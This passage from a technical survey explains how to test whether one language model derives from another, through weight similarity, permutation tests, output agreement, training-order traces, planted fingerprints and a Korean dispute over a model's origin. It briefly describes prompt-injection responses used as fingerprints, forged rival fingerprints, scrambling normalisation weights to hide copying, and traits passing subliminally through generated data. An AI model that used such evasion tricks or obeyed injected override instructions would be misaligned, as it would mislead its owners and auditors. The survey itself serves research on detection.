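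### Centred residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury start from the product of a feed-forward part's outgoing and incoming weights, a square grid *M* with *d* rows and *d* columns. In most language models, each part of a layer adds a correction to the numbers passing through it, instead of replacing them. Training such a model makes the diagonal of *M*, from top left to bottom right, unusually strong. This happens in every model of this type, so it says nothing about ancestry, and Thakur and Khoury subtract it:

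*R = M − (t/d) × I*

Here *t* is the sum of the diagonal entries, and *I* is the grid with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If *M* has the rows (−5, 1) and (2, −3), then *t* is −8 and *t/d* is −4. Subtracting −4 from each diagonal entry leaves the rows (−1, 1) and (2, 1). The program compares these remainders between two models by cosine similarity, works out which layers correspond, and averages the results. Subtracting the common part reduced the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

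For their main test, Thakur and Khoury trained eight small GPT-2-type models, each with about 30 million weights, on simple children's stories. They kept three for the final test and made seven descendants from each by further training, adding an adapter, pruning or quantising, which gave 21 related pairs. The 24 unrelated pairs were 21 pairs of independent models and three pairs of a model and a student distilled from it into fresh weights. The score separated every related pair from every unrelated one. The lowest related score was 0.855, for a model that had lost 70 per cent of its weights to pruning, and the highest unrelated score was 0.004.

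Plain cosine similarity also separated all 45 pairs, so this test doesn't show that the more elaborate method is better in ordinary cases. The elaborate method has the advantage that reordering the hidden units doesn't change its score.

They then compared Llama 2 with ten public models of the same shape. Two ordinary fine-tunes scored above 0.99, and CodeLlama scored 0.336. The paper's text gives scores below 0.00005 for all seven independent models, but its table lists one of them, OpenLLaMA, at 0.0004, which is still only about 1/840 of CodeLlama's score.

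### What a clean record shows about errors

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, combines several of these signals. It measures the cosine similarity of a sample of the two models' weights, and also compares the spread of the weights, their singular values, and the small sets of numbers that rescale values between layers. A formula turns the results into a probability that one model derives from the other, and the tool reports a match if that probability is 0.90 or above.

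Bin Adil and Aamir tested their tool on 13 models whose developers had documented the parent, and on 107 unrelated pairs. It picked the right parent for all 13 and produced no false positives. It gave the weakest true match a probability of 0.94 and the strongest unrelated pair 0.66. These figures are probabilities, unlike the similarity scores from the other methods, and Bin Adil and Aamir warn that the ranking of the pairs is more reliable than the probabilities because they fitted the formula to artificial models. The tool withholds judgement between 0.50 and 0.90. They say that no pair in this test fell in that range, but the unrelated pair at 0.66 did.

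A test that makes no errors in 107 comparisons could still produce almost three false accusations in every hundred. If the true rate of false positives is *r* and the comparisons are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in 107 is (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁷. That chance is 5 per cent when *r* is about 2.8 per cent, which is therefore the upper limit on the rate at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence.

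The true limit is higher because the pairs are not independent. They are drawn from the same 13 models and eight candidate parents, so an oddity in one model could affect many pairs. If the evidence were worth only eight independent observations, one for each candidate parent, the upper limit would be about 31 per cent. The true limit lies somewhere between that figure and the one that treats every pair as independent.

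Searching a whole database makes a false match more likely than making a single comparison, as it does with DNA profiles of roses. The tool's database contains 37 base models. If each comparison had a 2.8 per cent chance of a false match, and the errors were independent, a scan of an original model would produce at least one false match 65 per cent of the time. The gap between 0.66 and the reporting threshold of 0.90 suggests that the real rate is much lower, but a larger test would be needed to show how much.

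The same caution applies to *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026), which matched up the weights of two models before comparing them and classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs correctly. With no errors among the 90 unrelated pairs, the true rate of false matches could still be as high as about 3.3 per cent, and this figure again does not allow for models that appear in several pairs.

### P-values from independent models

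A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the models are independent. Thakur and Khoury calculate one by scoring the reference model against *n* models known to be independent of it. If the suspect is also independent, it is one more model of the same kind, so each of the *n* + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score, and the probability that the suspect does is 1/(*n* + 1).

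With seven independent models of Llama 2's shape, the p-value can't go below 1/8, or 0.125. CodeLlama gets 0.125 with its score of 0.336 and would get the same value with a score of 0.0005, because the method uses only the ranking. To reach 0.01, an investigator would need 99 independent controls. Comparing more descendants of the same seven models would not help because, as Thakur and Khoury point out, the sample size is the number of independent starting points, not the number of pairs.

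The CodeLlama match is more convincing than the formal result indicates. Billions of unrelated numbers would agree very little by chance, and the seven controls give no reason to think that an independent model could score near 0.336. But this argument relies on assumptions about how the scores of unrelated models behave, and seven models are too few to test those assumptions well.

### P-values from shuffled copies

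Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found a way to make controls without training more models, by shuffling a finished model's hidden units, whose order is arbitrary. The usual training methods treat all units alike, so if a model's random starting weights had come in a different order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that order. Training was therefore equally likely to produce any shuffled version of the model.

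To test models A and B, the investigator measures the similarity of their weights, then shuffles A's hidden units at random and measures again. Doing this 99 times gives 100 scores, including the original. If the models are independent, the original order of A's units is unrelated to B, so the original score has a 1 in 100 chance of being the highest. If B is a fine-tune of A, its units are still in A's order, so the original score will stand out. The lowest possible p-value with 99 shuffles is 0.01, and more shuffles allow a lower one.

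Each comparison is slow when models have billions of weights, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a shortcut. For each layer, a program pairs every hidden unit in A with a similar one in B, maximizing the total similarity. In related models, unit 1 mostly pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on, whereas in independent models the pairing is random. Spearman's rank correlation, a standard statistic, measures how well the order agrees and gives a p-value for the layer. Fisher's method then combines the layers' p-values. For example, three layers with p-values of 0.05 each would give a combined value of about 0.006.

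They applied these tests to 21 public models with the same design as Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. For all 69 related pairs, the shortcut gave p-values smaller than the computer could represent. For the 141 independent pairs, the p-values were scattered between 0 and 1, as expected, so some would fall below any fixed cut-off by chance. A cut-off of 0.01 should produce one or two false positives among them on average. The related pairs scored so far below 0.01 that a much stricter cut-off would not have missed any of them.

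Zhu and colleagues also trained two models with the OLMo design and 7 billion weights on the same text by the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the text. They ran four tests at each of four stages of training. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, about what chance would produce. This experiment is the closest equivalent to convergent breeding, and the tests did not make the two models look related. However, it covers only an early stage of training, because it ended after 18 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the number used to train Llama 2.

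The shuffling test fails if somebody has reordered B's units. For that case, Zhu and colleagues rely on the two sets of incoming weights that each hidden unit has in most recent models, since any reordering has to move both sets together. Their program matches A's units to B's twice, once using the layer's responses through each set, and checks whether the two matchings agree. They have no proof that the result is a true p-value, but it behaved like one on the 141 independent pairs of models and was close to zero for all the related pairs.

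This version can also compare individual layers of models that differ in size. Meta had said it made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B. The test identified which of the larger model's 32 layers supplied the smaller model's 28 layers.

### Working out the proportions of a merge

A merge is a weighted average of its parents, so its weights contain information about the recipe. Bin Adil and Aamir recover it by least squares. The tool samples the same positions in every model. If *y* is the list of sampled weights from the merge and *x₁*, *x₂* and so on are the lists from the possible parents, it looks for the shares α that make the following total as small as possible:

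*the sum, over all positions, of (y − α₁x₁ − α₂x₂ − …)²*

The parents' shares must add up to 1. Without this constraint the calculation is unreliable, because the parents are usually fine-tunes of the same base and have nearly identical weights. With it, the program can use the differences between the parents. Suppose one parent has weights of 1.02 and 2.00, the other has 1.00 and 2.03, and the merge has 1.012 and 2.012. The merge differs from the second parent by 0.012 and −0.018, and the first parent differs from the second by 0.020 and −0.030. The ratio is 0.6 in both positions, so the merge is 60 per cent the first parent and 40 per cent the second.

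For a public model called NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, whose creator had published the recipe, the tool estimated the two parents' shares at 0.644 and 0.356. In the recipe, each parent's share averages one half across the layers, but the proportions vary by layer, with opposite patterns for the attention and feed-forward parts. The fit gives more influence to the places where the parents differ most, which would explain the uneven result. The layer-by-layer fit is better evidence than these overall shares that the method works. Its estimates for the attention weights had a correlation of 0.999 with the published pattern and were never off by more than 0.048.

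Another merge, Monarch-7B, had three parents with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool estimated the shares as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 but did not classify the model as a merge. It does so only if the mixture removes at least 30 per cent of the error that the best single parent leaves. An ordinary fine-tune can reach about 25 per cent by chance when the tool has an extra model to fit. Monarch-7B reached only 22 per cent, partly because its recipe had discarded many of the parents' changes at random. A threshold low enough to catch it would also have misclassified some ordinary fine-tunes as merges.

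The investigator must also supply the list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left one model's true parent off the list, the program assigned a 44 per cent share to one of the model's grandparents. The shares then reflected resemblance between relatives rather than how the model was made.

### Where to put the threshold

The highest unrelated score and the lowest related score vary greatly from one method to another:

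| Method and test | Highest unrelated score | Lowest related score |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, LLaMA-7B (Zeng and colleagues) | 0.015 | 0.996 |
| Spread of attention weights (Chen and colleagues) | 0.956 | 0.997 |
| Trace (Chen and colleagues) | 0.62 | 0.997 |
| Centred signature, small GPT-2 models (Thakur and Khoury) | 0.004 | 0.855 |
| Centred signature, Llama 2 (Thakur and Khoury) | 0.0004 | 0.336 |

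The scores for unrelated models, on both the spread of attention weights and Trace, come from comparing models by different developers. Models of different sizes in the same family can score higher. For example, the versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion weights scored 0.984 on the spread of their attention weights.

Seed companies set a separate threshold for each crop and type of marker, and the table shows that models need the same treatment. A threshold of 0.9 would work for cosine similarity in the first test, but it would produce false positives on the spread of attention weights and miss CodeLlama on the centred signature. The right threshold can also change with the architecture alone. When Thakur and Khoury applied their method to small, simple networks that were not language models, independent networks scored as high as 0.20. A score of 0.1 would be unremarkable there,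 but it is 250 times the highest unrelated score in the Llama 2 test. An investigator therefore needs a baseline from unrelated pairs of the same architecture, or a method such as shuffling that creates its own controls.

Ordinary fine-tunes resemble plant varieties with a single parent, such as mutants. They keep nearly everything from their parent, and the gap between them and unrelated models is so wide that the exact threshold hardly matters. The analogy fails after long further training, when a model can lose two-thirds of its similarity to its parent, more than any mutant rose would. The small descendant models in Thakur and Khoury's study all scored above 0.85, but a threshold of 0.5 based on those scores would have wrongly classified CodeLlama as unrelated to Llama 2.

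A merged model resembles a plant variety with two or more parents. One parent's share can range from 0 to 100 per cent, so someone has to decide how large a share makes the models related. In an experiment with artificial merges, Thakur and Khoury classed a merge as related if at least half of it came from the reference model. A merge with a 25 per cent share therefore counted as unrelated, although it plainly contained the reference model's weights. Half may be a sensible threshold for deciding who deserves credit, but reporting the estimated shares is safer for tracing a fault.

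### Direction, layer counts and distillation

Like Thakur and Khoury's score, the other measures don't show which model came first. Zhu and colleagues found that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Llama 2 70B. The test alone could not show whether Mistral had started from Llama 2, Meta had started from Mistral's model, or both had started from a third model.

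Some tools also require the models to have the same shape. Thakur and Khoury's method requires the same number of layers and the same width. When Bin Adil and Aamir tried their tool on SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, it reported no match and noted that the layer counts differed. Anyone who overlooked the note could mistake the result for evidence of independence. The methods of Wang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues can handle such changes because they first search for corresponding layers.

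Someone trying to hide a model's origin may also be able to weaken these signals, so a high score is stronger evidence that one model was derived from the other than a low score is that the two are independent.

None of these methods can detect distillation into fresh weights. In the GPT-2 test, the three students scored about 0.002 against their teachers, no higher than unrelated models. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Chen and colleagues gave the resulting model a Trace score of 0.999 against Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which correctly identifies the source of its weights but gives no evidence of the distillation from R1.

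The tests also require access to the weights of both models. Many companies let customers use a model only through a website or a programming interface, without releasing the weights. An outsider who suspects that one of these models was derived from another can examine only its answers.

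## Comparing outputs and checking for planted marks

A closed model's answers depend partly on how the company runs it. *AdaptPrint* (2026) points out that the company may add hidden instructions to every prompt, change how randomly the model picks words, and filter out some questions and answers. A test therefore has to distinguish the model's own behavior from the effects of this setup.

### Family trees from short answers

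*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) borrows a method from population genetics. Geneticists compare two populations by how often each variant of a gene, called an allele, occurs in each. *PhyloLM* treats each model as a population, each prompt as a gene, and each continuation of the prompt as an allele.

Their prompts were lines of mathematics or computer code, cut off partway. A useful prompt leaves some doubt about what follows, since nearly every model completes "May the force be with" in the same way. They collected 32 continuations of each of 128 prompts and compared only the first four characters, because models divide words into tokens differently. The similarity of two models is:

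*S = ΣP₁P₂ / √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²)*

*P₁* and *P₂* are the shares of each model's continuations that begin in a particular way, and the sums cover every prompt and every beginning. Suppose one model continues a prompt with "then" 24 times and "thus" 8 times, while another uses each word 16 times. The similarity on that prompt alone is 0.89. A standard program converts the similarities into distances and draws a tree.

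With mathematics prompts, the tree matched the history that developers had published for a group of models descended from Mistral 7B. When Yax and colleagues used code prompts instead, the branches were still right but the root was in the wrong place. The program also assumes that ancestors are extinct, so it puts an ancestor that still exists, such as Mistral 7B, at the tip of a branch alongside its descendants, and an investigator can't tell from the tree which model came first.

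The larger trees covered 111 open models and 45 closed ones. Most models fell into their known families, but OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were mixed together, although they come from different developers. All three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Yax and colleagues also had to put most of the closed models in a separate tree because chat services add text to the prompt, and two models that receive different prompts are not compared on the same "gene".

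The distances predicted about half of the variation in the models' scores on standard benchmarks. They are therefore useful for estimating what a new model can do, but they are uncertain evidence of ancestry because they evidently reflect ability as well as descent.

### Agreement with a parent and with controls

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for whether a suspect model comes from a particular parent. The investigator sends the same random fragments of text to the suspect, the possible parent and several control models known not to be the suspect's ancestors, then compares only the first token of each reply. If the suspect and the possible parent give the same token for 700 of 1,000 prompts, their agreement is 0.7.

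The investigator then uses a z-test, a standard way to compare two proportions, to check whether the suspect could agree more with the parent than with a control just because of luck in the choice of prompts. The investigator reports derivation only if the suspect agrees significantly more with the parent than with every control, after correcting for running several tests.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections of Hugging Face models that together included 483 derived models. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 per cent of the derivations they reported were real (the precision), and they found 80 to 90 per cent of the real ones (the recall). In the collection of smaller models, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased recall from 56 to 77 per cent but reduced precision from 95 to 92 per cent.

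More data can make a positive result less reliable as evidence of descent. Suppose the suspect agrees with the supposed parent on 62 per cent of prompts and with the closest control on 60 per cent. With 1,000 prompts, the p-value is about 0.18, so the gap could easily be luck. With 10,000, it is about 0.002. The larger test correctly detects that the suspect is slightly more like the supposed parent, but two models can be slightly alike for reasons other than descent.

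Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compared two versions of Pythia, a model with 1.4 billion weights, that the research group EleutherAI had trained in separate runs. One was trained on a large text collection called the Pile, and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. Their outputs matched on 79.8 per cent of prompts. A fine-tune of the first version matched it on only 77.1 per cent, and the closest control on 64.5 per cent. Nikolić and colleagues' test would have given a p-value of about 0.00001 for the two Pythia models, wrongly indicating that one was derived from the other.

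Kuditipudi and colleagues took their prompts from the Pile, which probably increased the agreement. Even so, the example shows a basic limit of the test, whose p-value accounts for luck in the choice of prompts but not for the chance that two independently trained models behave alike. A control model trained on the same text would reveal the problem, but few developers publish their training data.

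The choice of controls matters a great deal. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55 per cent in the collection of larger models and to below 10 per cent in the other, which included specialised medical and coding models. Coding models resemble one another, so general-purpose controls make an ordinary resemblance between two of them look like evidence of derivation.

Newer methods are designed to get more information from each question. *SetPrint* (2026) compares how models' answers change when the investigator swaps neighbouring letters in five words of a prompt. It uses four prompts, each with four misspelled versions, and collects ten answers to each original and misspelled prompt, or 200 answers per model.

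### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues' own test uses the order of the base model's training text. Developers normally shuffle the text before training, so an independent model could match that order only by luck. A model memorizes recent training text better than earlier text, but traces of the earlier text remain.

The base model's developer, who has a record of the training order, takes a large random sample of short passages from the training text and measures the probability the suspect assigns to each one. Some passages are easy for any model to predict, so the developer corrects for this using the probabilities from an unrelated model. The developer then measures the rank correlation between the corrected probabilities and the passages' positions in the training order. If the suspect is independent of the base model, the expected correlation is zero, even if both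 learned from the same text, because nothing connects the suspect to that particular shuffle.

The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. For a correlation *r* over *n* passages, the test statistic is roughly *r*√*n*. With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 passages give a statistic of 1, which could easily arise by chance. A million passages give a statistic of 10, which chance would produce less than once in 10²³ attempts.

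Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 fine-tunes of Pythia models and 12 models from the OLMo family. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for 25 of the Pythia fine-tunes and below 10⁻⁴ for every OLMo model. The test largely failed to detect three Pythia fine-tunes, which had p-values between 0.03 and 0.64. All three were small and had become much worse than their base models at predicting ordinary text. The test also revealed that a widely used Pythia model was mislabelled. It was supposedly trained on the text without duplicates, but it matched the training order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

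Many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities, but an investigator can estimate them by asking the model to continue each passage and checking whether it produces the right next token. With three million passages, even one attempt per passage gave a p-value of 0.00016. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that testing the commercial model GPT-4.1 mini would cost about $179 at May 2025 prices.

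Sometimes the investigator has only published text, such as the posts of a social media account. One approach is to count the short phrases that the text shares with each part of the base model's training data, which requires at least several hundred thousand tokens of text. The other is to retrain the last part of the base model several times with the data in a different order, then check whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. This worked with 320 tokens on tiny models, but it stopped working once the developer had fine-tuned the suspect model on an amount of text as small as 1 per cent of the base model's training data.

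The main obstacle is that developers usually keep the training order secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders can check the result. The record would need a reliable date, because a dishonest developer could query a rival's model and then invent an order that fits its probabilities. If the developer deposited the record before the suspect model existed, the result would also show which model influenced the other, because a model can't contain traces of an order chosen after it was trained.

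### Activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. An investigator needs the model's weights to obtain them, so tests based on activations don't work on closed models. But like output tests, these tests compare what the models do with the same text, and they can work even when changes to a model make a direct comparison of weights fail.

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) runs pairs of models on 200 questions and records the activations at one layer. For each model, it tabulates how similar the activations for each question are to those for every other question. It then measures how well the two models' tables agree using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1. The tables are the same size for every model, so the method can compare models of different widths. Reordering the activations doesn't change the score.

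Models derived from Llama 2 scored 0.96 against it on average, compared with 0.24 for unrelated models. Llemma, whose weights differed greatly from Llama 2's, scored 0.996. The pruned Sheared-LLaMA models all scored above 0.92.

Later studies found a much smaller gap. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 14 newer models from seven families. Unrelated pairs scored 0.72 on average and related pairs 0.84, with some overlap between the two groups.

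Part of the problem is that CKA gives high scores to almost anything when there are 200 questions and thousands of activations for each. Tang and colleagues got 0.976 for two sets of random numbers, and a corrected formula reduced this to 0.001. But the correction lowered the average for unrelated models only to 0.65, and one Qwen3 model still scored higher against an older Qwen2.5 model than against its own fine-tune. Tang and colleagues think that models trained on similar text for similar purposes represent it in similar ways. Models with the same architectures but random weights were much less alike, which supports this explanation.

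These results weaken some of the original evidence. Zhang and colleagues counted scores of 0.67 and 0.62 as correctly identifying two of the models behind the merged model FuseLLM, but both scores are below Tang and colleagues' average for unrelated pairs. The scores for another merged model, FuseChat, match those for three pruned Llama models to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

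REEF's accuracy also depends on the task. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) built a shared set of test models, LeaFBench, for their survey *SoK*. On 65 of these models, *SELF* (2025) found that REEF detected 62.7 per cent of related models at a threshold that allowed 1 per cent false positives. REEF also missed a merge that contained only a small share of TinyLlama, as did the weight-based methods in the same comparison. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), REEF ranked the true source first in 15 of 22 cases and among the top three in 21. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a perfect score on 48 models, but REEF only had to pick the right base model from six families. An investigator can use a ranking to decide which models to examine more closely, but the top-ranked candidate may be unrelated if the true parent is not on the list.

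### Planted fingerprints

An owner who expects copying can train a secret response into the model before releasing it. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes two earlier schemes. In Instructional Fingerprinting, the owner teaches the model to answer eight prompts of random characters with the same random key. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the eight prompts and looks for at least one reply with the key. Scalable Fingerprinting uses 1,024 ordinary questions with slightly wrong answers, such as "Deutsch" for the official language of Germany.

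An unrelated model is very unlikely to produce a random key, but a prompt of random characters looks strange, so a company could easily filter it out. Ordinary questions attract less attention, but an unrelated model may also answer "Deutsch", so the owner needs to ask many questions and compare the answers with those from models without the mark.

The marks often disappear when somebody modifies the model. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, the 48 test models, which had been modified in various ways, gave the secret answer in 52.1 per cent of tests for Instructional Fingerprinting and 58.3 per cent for another scheme, Chain & Hash. These averages don't separate fine-tuning from merging. Earlier research on image classifiers, which Thakur and Khoury cite, found no scheme that reliably survived both fine-tuning and pruning.

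A missing mark is therefore weak evidence of independence. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a suspect model derives from a marked one, and the mark survives in 52 per cent of descendants. If the investigator finds no mark, the chance falls only to about 32 per cent. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* proposes a sturdier mark, a slight statistical bias in the model's choice of words when it writes about a particular subject.

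If the check finds a mark, the owner still has to prove that it was there first. Anyone can question a finished model until it gives some odd answers, then claim to have planted them. Someone who copies a model can also plant a second mark in the copy and accuse the real owner of theft. Tang and colleagues cite research showing that conventional fingerprints are open to such false claims.

The owner can guard against this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the list of secret questions and answers before releasing the model. A hash is a short code that anyone can calculate from the list but that doesn't reveal its contents. When the owner later discloses the list, others can confirm that it matches the hash. Chain & Hash also uses a hash to choose the answers, so the owner can't pick ones that a suspect model already gives. If a rival has added a second mark, the real owner should be able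 to produce an earlier version of the model without it, whereas every version the rival has will also contain the owner's mark.

None of this helps an owner whose model is already public without a mark. For such models, *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, by Hu, Jiang and colleagues, describes a way to find distinctive responses that the model already gives to prompt injections, which are instructions in the input that override the model's original ones. Because the owner chooses these responses after release, the date of the choice proves little, and the evidence depends on showing that unrelated models respond differently.

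### Similar answers without shared weights

An output test may well detect a student model that started from random weights and was trained to imitate a teacher, a case that weight tests miss. But the investigator can't tell from the result whether the suspect model started from the teacher's weights or was trained to imitate its text. Two models trained separately on the same data can also produce much the same result.

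| How the suspect was made | Similarity of weights | Agreement of outputs | Training-order test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from the reference model | Usually high | Usually high | Usually positive |
| Distilled from it into random weights | Near zero | Can be high | Not tested |
| Trained separately on the same text | Near zero | Can be high | Negative |

If two models produce similar outputs but have unrelated weights, that suggests distillation or shared data. An investigator can't compare weights when one of the models is closed. The training-order test could rule out shared data, but it might not distinguish fine-tuning from distillation. A student trained on a base model's text is not independent of that model's training run, so it could pick up faint traces of the training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested fine-tuned and averaged models, but not distilled ones.

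A planted mark may help distinguish inherited weights from distillation, because a student model is unlikely to learn a secret response if nobody asked the teacher the secret question while collecting the training text. Finding the mark in a suspect model would point to inherited weights. Its absence would be consistent with distillation, independent training, or a fine-tune that had lost the mark.

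The requirement of predominant derivation in plant breeders' law would exclude a student model trained from random weights, because the student copies the teacher's behavior (the phenotype) but not its weights (the genotype). That rule suits a system meant to leave breeders free to pursue the same traits through their own crosses. It would be too narrow for tracing a fault, since a student can learn the fault from the teacher's answers. Some legal definitions for AI do include distillation.

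### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can pick up a trait from text that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment, in which researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, ask it to continue lists of numbers, and then fine-tune a student on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chooses cats and enthuses about them, although the training data contained no mention of animals.

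The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student had started from the same weights. Numbers from one family of models generally did not pass the trait to another. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason. Training the teacher to have a trait moves its weights from their starting point. If the student starts at the same point, one sufficiently small step of training to imitate the teacher's outputs can't move it away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. A student that starts elsewhere uses its weights differently, so imitating the numbers need not give it the trait.

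The argument covers a single small step, and experiments with full training have been less consistent. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, fine-tuned through the company's service, and also showed it in a Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) reported it in one of Google's Gemma models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to fine-tuning with low-rank adapters (LoRA). OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so outsiders can't check whether this explains the most reliable results.

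Suppose two models share a strange preference that nothing in the student's known training data explains. Given what is known about subliminal learning, the shared preference makes it more likely that they started from the same weights, but one need not be a fine-tune of the other. Both may be fine-tunes of a third model, with the preference passing from one to the other through generated text. A failure to pass on the preference is weak evidence about ancestry, because the effect is unreliable even between models with the same starting weights. And if the training text expressed the preference openly, the student could have learned it in the ordinary way from a model with entirely different weights.

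A weight test would show that two such models are related, but not how the trait passed between them. To see what each developer changed, the investigator would also need the weights of their common base. Bin Adil and Aamir observe that separate fine-tuning runs usually change the weights in almost unrelated directions. If the second model contains most of the first one's changes, its developer probably started from the first model. A slight overlap would be harder to interpret, because Cloud and colleagues' argument implies that training on the first model's text also moves the second model's weights slightly towards the first model's.

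## Public disputes over model origins and the records produced in them

On 1 January 2026 Seok-hyun Ko, the head of the Korean company Sionic AI, publicly accused its rival Upstage of copying. Ko claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B, a language model with 100 billion weights, came from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model by the Chinese company Zhipu. Building on GLM was acceptable in itself, and Prime Intellect had openly fine-tuned it to make INTELLECT-3. But Upstage was one of five teams in a South Korean government project that required them to train their models from scratch. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the first evaluation was due to start on 5 January and would eliminate one team.

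Ko's evidence came from the normalisation weights. Before each attention or feed-forward part, a language model rescales the numbers passing through it to keep them from growing or shrinking too much, then multiplies each one by its own normalisation weight. In Solar and GLM, each list of these weights has 4,096 entries. Ko compared the two models' lists by cosine similarity and found scores of about 0.97 to 0.99. Scores that high would be close to conclusive for the large grids that hold nearly all of a model's weights, since the unrelated models in Zeng and colleagues' test scored at most 0.015.

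### Why lists of positive numbers look alike

About half the weights in the large grids are negative. When a program multiplies two unrelated lists of these weights entry by entry, the positive and negative products roughly cancel, so the cosine similarity is near zero. Normalisation weights usually start at 1 and stay positive during training, so their products don't cancel, and even unrelated lists can have a high cosine similarity.

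Suppose one model has normalisation weights of 0.8, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2, and another has 0.8, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.2. Knowing that a weight is high in the first model gives no clue about the same weight in the second, yet the cosine similarity of the two lists is 4.00/4.16, or 0.96. Subtracting the mean of each list, which is 1, leaves −0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2. The products of the matching entries are now 0.04, −0.04, −0.04 and 0.04, which add up to zero, so the cosine similarity is also zero.

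Cosine similarity after this subtraction is the Pearson correlation, *r*. If *c₁* and *c₂* are each list's standard deviation divided by its mean, the two measures are related as follows:

*cosine similarity = (1 + r c₁c₂) / √((1 + c₁²)(1 + c₂²))*

In the example, *c₁* and *c₂* are both 0.2. The cosine similarity would be 1 if the lists were identical and 0.92 if they were exact opposites, with every high weight in one paired with a low weight in the other. Any score Ko could have found on lists like these would therefore have looked impressive.

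In *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, Ko's own company, Sionic AI, later redid the comparison with the means removed. In the layer where Solar and GLM had looked most alike, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.02. The average over all layers was about 0.01, while two unrelated lists of 4,096 numbers typically have a correlation of about 0.016, positive or negative, by chance. Somebody might have inserted or removed layers, so the company also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. The average correlation was 0.013 for layers in the same position and 0.011 for layers in different positions.

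The new analysis included the controls that the first lacked. Phi, a Microsoft model with no known connection to either company, scored about 0.99 against both Solar and GLM before the subtraction and 0.01 to 0.02 after it. INTELLECT-3 scored about 1.0 against GLM before and after. Sionic AI found that more than 90 per cent of the normalisation weights in INTELLECT-3's first three layers had changed slightly, which suggests that the high score was not due to Prime Intellect leaving those weights out of its training.

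One of the published figures must be wrong. The analysis gives the cosine similarities for matching layers a mean of 0.9497 and a standard deviation of 0.0012, but a single layer at 0.99 among 47 would raise the standard deviation to at least 0.006. Anyone can recalculate the figures, because both models' weights are public.

The correction removed Ko's evidence of copying, but it does not prove that Solar is independent. Ritch (2026), whose *Spanner* method compares models of different shapes, explains that multiplying a normalisation weight by any positive number and dividing the matching row of the next grid by the same number leaves the model's output unchanged. A copyist could scramble every normalisation weight this way, reducing the correlation with the original to about zero. Sionic AI itself concluded that these weights were not enough to decide the matter and recommended tests that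 use the rest of the model.

### Upstage opens its training records

On 2 January, without waiting for the new analysis, Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, held a session in Seoul for about 70 people from industry and government, with some 2,000 more watching online. According to Digital Today, Kim disclosed the model's training logs and its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

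Kim also made several arguments that needed no records. He was right that normalisation weights give high cosine similarities between independent models. He was also right that they make up only about 0.0004 per cent of Solar, since two lists of 4,096 weights in each of 48 layers come to about 393,000 of the model's 100 billion weights. But he then said that the other 99.9996 per cent was therefore completely different from other models. Ko had not compared those weights, so the accusation provided no evidence about whether they differed.

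Kim's argument about the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, was also weaker than it sounded. Solar's tokenizer has 196,000 entries and GLM's has about 150,000, and they share about 80,000. Kim gave the overlap as 41 per cent and said that related tokenizers usually share more than 70 per cent. Measured against GLM's smaller list, the overlap is 53 per cent. More importantly, a developer can replace a tokenizer and keep the rest of the model. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, did this to a small Qwen model. They discarded the weights that represent each token, gave the model another tokenizer, and trained it on 12 billion tokens. Their test compares how two models represent the tokens they share. The result was not significant after 1.6 billion tokens of training, but after 4.8 billion the test correctly matched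 all 896 positions in the model's internal lists of numbers with those of the original.

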